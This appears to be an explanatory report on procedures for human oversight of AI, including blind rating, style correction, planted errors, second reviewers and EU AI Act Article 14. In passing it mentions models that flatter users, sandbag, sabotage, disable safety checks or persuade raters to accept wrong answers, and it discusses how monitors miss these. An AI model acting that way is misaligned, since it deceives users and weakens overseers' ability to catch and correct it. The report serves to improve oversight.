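The evidence for these procedures is uneven and often indirect. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, and researchers are only beginning to study what people do in real workplaces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a general framework for oversight but says that nobody yet understands the conditions under which it works.

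### What the overseer sees

In blind rating, the rater doesn't know which model or company produced an answer, which prevents errors that come from the source's reputation. The Greek teachers, for example, corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Hiding who gave the grade would have prevented this difference. Blinding takes little effort and suits raters who compare models, especially employees comparing their own company's model with a competitor's.

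Blinding doesn't make the answer itself less persuasive. The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues didn't know which answers came from the trained model, yet they accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers about long passages. Blinding can also hide useful information. If one model gets 2% of legal questions wrong and another gets 30% wrong, a rater should be more suspicious of the second, but she can't be if she doesn't know which model wrote the answer. For the same reason, monitors usually need to know which system they are watching.

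A developer could go further and have a second model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before raters see it. This should help raters who take length, jargon or a confident tone as signs of knowledge. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence but were no more accurate, so removing the extra length should remove that error. But rewriting has side effects, so raters may not become more accurate overall.

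Rewriting answers adds noise to the verdicts. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote answers to test AI judges, even a good judge changed many verdicts in both directions, so some of the changes probably had little to do with the feature under test. A rewriting model might also correct a mistake, introduce one, or smooth over a contradiction that would have alerted the rater. It might delete hedges too, which are useful if they appear in the answers that are wrong. A developer could limit these problems by telling the rewriter to keep every claim and statement of uncertainty, and by having different raters judge the original and rewritten versions. An expert could then check the pairs on which the two groups disagree.

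Rewriting answers in a neutral style suits raters who judge whether the answers are correct. It would be a mistake for red-teamers, who are often looking for problems with a model's tone. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered its users, and a tester who read only neutral rewrites of its answers might have missed this. Rewriting also wouldn't fix a one-sided argument, because the new version would still lack the evidence that the original left out.

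Statistical correction leaves the answers alone and adjusts the results afterwards. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between answers from two unnamed models, introduced a correction for length and formatting in 2024. The method adds a term for style to the formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + *b* × style gap))

The style gap might be how much longer A's answer is than B's. A regression on all the votes estimates the models' scores together with *b*, the effect of style, and the ranking uses only the scores. Suppose a long-winded model wins 60% of its votes against a terser one, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, the corrected gap is 0.11, and we would expect the model to win about 53% of votes if both wrote answers of the same length.

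This correction takes little work once the votes have been collected, but it relies on an assumption about cause and effect. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful information, and the regression can't separate that effect from a preference for length itself. In that case, the correction would penalise a model for being thorough. It also misses any feature that nobody measured. Headings and bullet points are easy to count, but measuring flattery or false confidence requires another judgment. Developers who want a high rank can exploit whatever features the formula leaves out.

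Style correction can make a ranking fairer without making any individual vote more accurate. It may help a company choose between two models, but a monitor who has to approve or stop a single action has no set of votes to correct.

### A probability in place of an explanation

An interface can also replace a model's fluent explanation with its estimated probability of being right. The aim is to reduce over-reliance on wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this replacement in *The Persuasion Paradox* with 100 university students, who each attempted 10 difficult visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of patterns with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. Twenty students worked alone. The other four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, and three of those groups also saw more information, such as a written explanation or the AI's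 probability for every candidate.

A second experiment gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In each experiment, the AI was right on 6 of the 10 items, so a student who always followed it would have scored 60%.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% |
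| Explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Heatmap of important image regions | 55.0% | – |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | – | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that none of the additions to the AI's answer, including probabilities and explanations, significantly improved students' accuracy on visual puzzles over the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities chose the correct answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% of those who read an explanation, but the differences in recovery from the AI's errors were not significant. The paper's first version, which had a different title, concluded that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and better recovery, a conclusion the revised version withdraws.

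The statistics in the first version were a weak basis for the stronger claim. Its overall test of accuracy included the students who had no help and scored 24.6%, so the result would almost certainly have been significant whether or not probabilities beat explanations. It also reported the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which is very unlikely for two different measures. A gap of 3.5 points between groups of 20 students, with 10 puzzles each, could easily arise by chance even if every answer were independent.

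In the recovery figures, a student counted as recovering only if they found the right candidate out of eight, so rejecting the AI's answer was not enough. The probability display listed all eight candidates, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could pick its second. This may explain how this group did better on the AI's mistakes than students without help did on the puzzles in general. An overseer who only has to decide whether to accept an output would gain nothing from seeing the AI's second choice.

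On the LSAT questions, explanations worked far better than the alternatives. Students who read them accepted more of the AI's right answers than any other group, and also recovered from more of its errors (47.5%, compared with 35.0% for probabilities). Simply trusting the AI more could not have produced both results. The students had the full argument in front of them and could check the AI's reasoning against it, whereas the judges in the story experiments never saw the story. The probabilities were also worse than on the visual puzzles, since the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

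The narrower claim that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy has better support. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations seemed to increase reliance on the AI without clearly improving accuracy or calibration. Fewer people outperformed the AI in the groups given persuasive explanations.

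An overseer might therefore ask for an explanation when she can check its steps, and for a probability when she can't, provided somebody has tested whether the model's probabilities match its accuracy. Monitors with too much to read could use probabilities to decide where to look. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and used the student's answer otherwise. The figure comes from answers students had already given, so the rule still needs a proper trial. The rule would also accept every confident mistake, and a red-teamer who suspects a model of deception shouldn't use the model's confidence to decide what to examine.

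### What feedback the overseer gets

A rater who never learns which of her verdicts were wrong is unlikely to become better calibrated. With scored forecasts, she states the probability that each output is right, and someone later establishes whether at least some of them were. She is then scored under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. This procedure addresses misplaced confidence and keeps her belief about an output separate from her decision about what to do with it.

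The debate experiments by Michael and colleagues used such scores, along with a leaderboard, and showed judges the right answer after every session, but the judges were still overconfident. They might have been even more overconfident without feedback, but the experiments had no group without it to compare. The judges may also have had too little practice, since the 413 sessions average about 22 for each of the 19 participants, spread over four set-ups.

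A person who has made only a few forecasts can hardly tell whether she is overconfident. Suppose she reports 90% confidence on each of 20 answers and is right about 16, when she should have been right about 18. A perfectly calibrated judge would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so her result could be bad luck. If she made 200 such forecasts and got 160 right, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. Raters who judge hundreds of answers a week could build up such a record quickly, but a red-teamer who audits five models a year could not.

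The main expense is finding the truth. If a doctor needs an hour to verify a medical answer, a developer can pay to check only a sample, which should be random. If doctors checked only the answers that raters had flagged, the raters would never learn about the errors they had missed. A red-teamer can't get feedback on whether a model has a hidden objective, but she can forecast something observable, such as how often the model will disable a safety check in the next 100 test scenarios. Overseers' pay or status must also depend on the score. Wen and colleagues paid programming raters in a way that encouraged claims of certainty, and the rules of the sandbagging game rewarded the investigators for exaggerating.

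### Planted errors

Many airports give security officers faster feedback. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that an officer could work for years without seeing one, and people who search for rare targets become more inclined to say that nothing is there. These airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The officer soon learns whether she caught the planted weapon, and managers record the share she catches. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers with low scores and make them pass a test before they return to screening.

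Planting errors helps when monitors stop paying attention or come to approve requests too easily. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 requests from an AI agent each day, one of which is harmful. Adding 20 harmful requests raises the share from 0.1% to about 2%, which gives her a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's coding study was in effect a planted-error test of monitors, and most testers approved a dangerous command slipped into their session. Without that test, users' high approval rate would have been hard to interpret.

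The best evidence that planted errors improve later checking comes from the automation experiments. Engineering students who had seen a diagnostic aid make one error were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis than students who had only read a warning. But the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of error, since people who had experienced missed alarms were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

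Planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors a reviewer is missing. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose a manager hides 20 errors among the outputs a reviewer has to check. The reviewer catches 13 of them, or 65%, and also flags 30 real errors, which an expert confirms. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 30 are about 65% of the total:

real errors ≈ 30 / 0.65 ≈ 46

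She has therefore missed about 16. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so she could have missed anywhere from 7 of about 37 real errors, at the highest rate, to 40 of about 70, at the lowest. Chance variation in which real errors she caught adds further uncertainty. If the manager had planted 100 errors and she had caught 65, the range would narrow to about 11 to 24 missed errors.

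Planting more errors does not fix the estimate if they are too easy to catch. If the reviewer catches 65% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, then there were 75 real errors and she missed 45, but the calculation would still give about 16 missed errors. A manager can check for this problem by collecting real errors found in other ways, such as through complaints or an expert's second review, and counting how many the reviewer had caught.

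Airports have had trouble making planted threats realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 X-ray images containing planted threats. After correcting for how they had selected the images, they found that 34% looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. When the weapon was among loose items in a tray, 65% of images looked wrong, compared with 8% when it was in a bag.

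An officer might learn to spot these oddities instead of weapons, and her score would then exaggerate her skill. Officers at this airport caught 88% of planted threats, but nobody knows what share of real ones they would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. Their study measured realism but did not test whether planted threats make officers better at finding real ones. The officers also knew that every image contained a planted threat and had time to study it, so they may have noticed flaws they would miss in a busy queue.

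Errors in text may be just as hard to plant well. If a developer asks a model to insert a false statistic into an answer, the new sentence may differ in style from those around it. Real errors that earlier raters missed would make better test items. The planted set should also include the errors people find hardest to spot, such as the omission of an important exception.

Another weakness of a catch rate is that a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything. The manager also needs to know how often the reviewer flags correct outputs, and can measure this by including some that experts have already verified. An auditing game can test red-teamers the same way if it includes harmless models as well as ones with a planted objective.

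Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an AI agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They propose testing the agent in the same way, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and seeing whether it admits that it can't. Their position paper draws together earlier research and does not test these ideas. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to meet the target without doing the job better.

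Planted errors suit raters and monitors best, because both handle many similar items. Airports that test screeners with planted weapons need almost no extra safeguard, because the weapons exist only on the screen. But a planted error in a medical answer or a computer program could reach a patient or a customer if the reviewer approves it, so the review software has to intercept it whatever the reviewer decides.

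Someone must also act on the errors that reviewers catch. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a company keeps up the appearance of control while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. It recommends testing whether reviewers can change outcomes. Planted errors can also test this, if the company checks whether a reviewer's flag would have led anyone to stop the output.

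### Who decides

An investigator who spends weeks talking with a model can become attached to it, or to her own theory about it. Her questions may also invite the answers she expects. One remedy is to have one person talk with the model and another read the transcript and decide what it shows. The second person has no rapport with the model and can recognize leading questions. Someone who hadn't taken part in Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA could have noticed from the transcripts that his questions invited it to agree that it was sentient.

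Direct evidence for this separation is thin. In the nearest example, an automated agent conducted the conversations and Sam Bowman then correctly picked out the saboteurs, but nobody gave the same task to an auditor who could question the models directly. In the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. This suggests a judge may lose little by staying out of the conversation, at least when someone else asks hard questions.

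Separation still leaves the second person open to persuasion, because she reads what the model wrote. The investigators in the sandbagging game spent much of their time on transcripts and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Information can also get lost before it reaches the person who decides. Bowman's automated agent noticed sabotage but left it out of two overall reports, so the person who decides needs the full record as well as a summary. She should also be able to request new tests.

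The person who talked with the model should still write down her impressions before she learns anyone else's opinion, so that the decision-maker can take them into account without leaving the decision to her. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and a transcript might not have conveyed that.

The procedure suits red-teamers, who investigate a few models at length. It would take too long for raters with thousands of answers to score. Monitors need a different kind of separation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's actions not be someone who benefits from the approval. A programmer whose coding agent asks for permission has a motive to grant it, because each approval brings the task closer to completion. An independent reviewer would not have this motive, but she would know less about the task, and the agent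 might have to wait for her.

A second reviewer can also catch what the first one missed. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's guide, *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), either one person reviews the other's decision, or both judge the case at the same time without seeing each other's answer. Judging separately keeps one reviewer's verdict from influencing the other's.

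How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each catches 65% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss an error only 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% of the time. Now suppose that half of the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of those, while the other half are persuasive and each catches 35%. They still catch 65% each on average, but the share that both miss becomes:

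0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.65² = 0.21

People reviewing a persuasive mimic are likely to make the same mistakes, because the qualities that mislead one reader tend to mislead the next. In the cockpit experiments, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Two reviewers who consult the same AI agent would share even more errors. A second reviewer with different evidence, such as the original documents or the agent's log of its actions, should help more than another person reading the same answer.

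Rotation has two purposes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, and between work with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and maintain their skills. The lawyer Johann Laux, whose proposals the European Union's guide sets out, wants term limits or rotation for auditors and review panels so that they don't become too close to the organisations they oversee. Short-term rotation suits monitors and raters, while long-term rotation suits red-teamers who work with one developer for years.

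Anthropic's coding study gives some reason to think shorter shifts would help, since testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. But it did not test whether a break or a new reviewer would have brought the refusal rate back up. Rotation also loses expertise, because when an overseer who has learned how a particular system fails moves on, her replacement has to start again. An employer could reduce this loss by rotating people within the day but keeping them on the same few systems.

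Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues against separating people too strictly. Drawing on sociological research, she contends that professionals develop expertise through dealings with colleagues, and that an AI system that sounds certain may discourage them from asking one another for advice. She thinks good oversight depends on contact among a system's users, its builders and the people it affects. The essay does not test how such contact affects error rates. Her view is compatible with independent judgment, because two reviewers can give their verdicts separately before discussing them.

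### Article 14 and the duty to keep overseers aware

European law treats awareness of overtrust as a formal part of oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must supply each system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of the possible tendency to trust the output too much or without thinking, which the Act calls automation bias.

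The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, set new dates for Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

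The same law weakened a more general duty to inform staff. Companies once had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

There is a reasonable case for requiring overseers to be aware of bias. Someone who doesn't know about a bias has no reason to correct for it, and giving a short notice takes almost no effort. Awareness may also make people more willing to accept inconvenient safeguards such as planted errors. Training about automation bias reduced one kind of error in the cockpit experiments, and forewarning halved a chatbot's influence on the policy views of British adults. This requirement also comes with a power to override the system, which an overseer would have little reason to use if she thought the system was always right.

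Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why this may not be enough. The Act places the awareness duty on the provider, but automation bias arises at the organisation that uses the system, where workload, time pressure and culture contribute to it. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each case may know about the bias and still have no time to check the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think the user organisation's separate duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers should cover these causes, but the Act doesn't spell this out. They also fear that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement to print a notice.

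They also raise the opposite danger, that a cautious provider may encourage overseers to doubt everything. Overseers who wrongly reject good outputs can also harm people, for instance by denying someone a loan. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human mistakes to machines taking over decisions. That is a defensible choice about where to set the threshold, but it does not help an overseer tell which outputs are wrong.

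Enforcement is even harder, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision doesn't prove that automation bias caused it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the European Union's guide. It's impossible to tell from this figure alone whether the officers deferred too much or the system was usually right. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a court would have to rely on expert witnesses for now, and propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

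They regard testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but expect regulators to find it too expensive to require everywhere. Planted errors could make such tests cheaper where a correct answer exists, because they produce many decisions with known answers. A regulator could then count the wrong outputs the overseers caught and the right ones they rejected, without having to establish what anyone was aware of. The test would need the overseers' normal workload and time limits, since those are among the causes of the bias.

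This would not work for every decision the Act covers. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold of 80%, but an overseer may still have to decide whether the selection was unfair under the law. To plant an error in such a case, someone would first have to settle what the right answer is.

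Article 14 requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether they did so, whatever the overseers know or feel about the machine. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.
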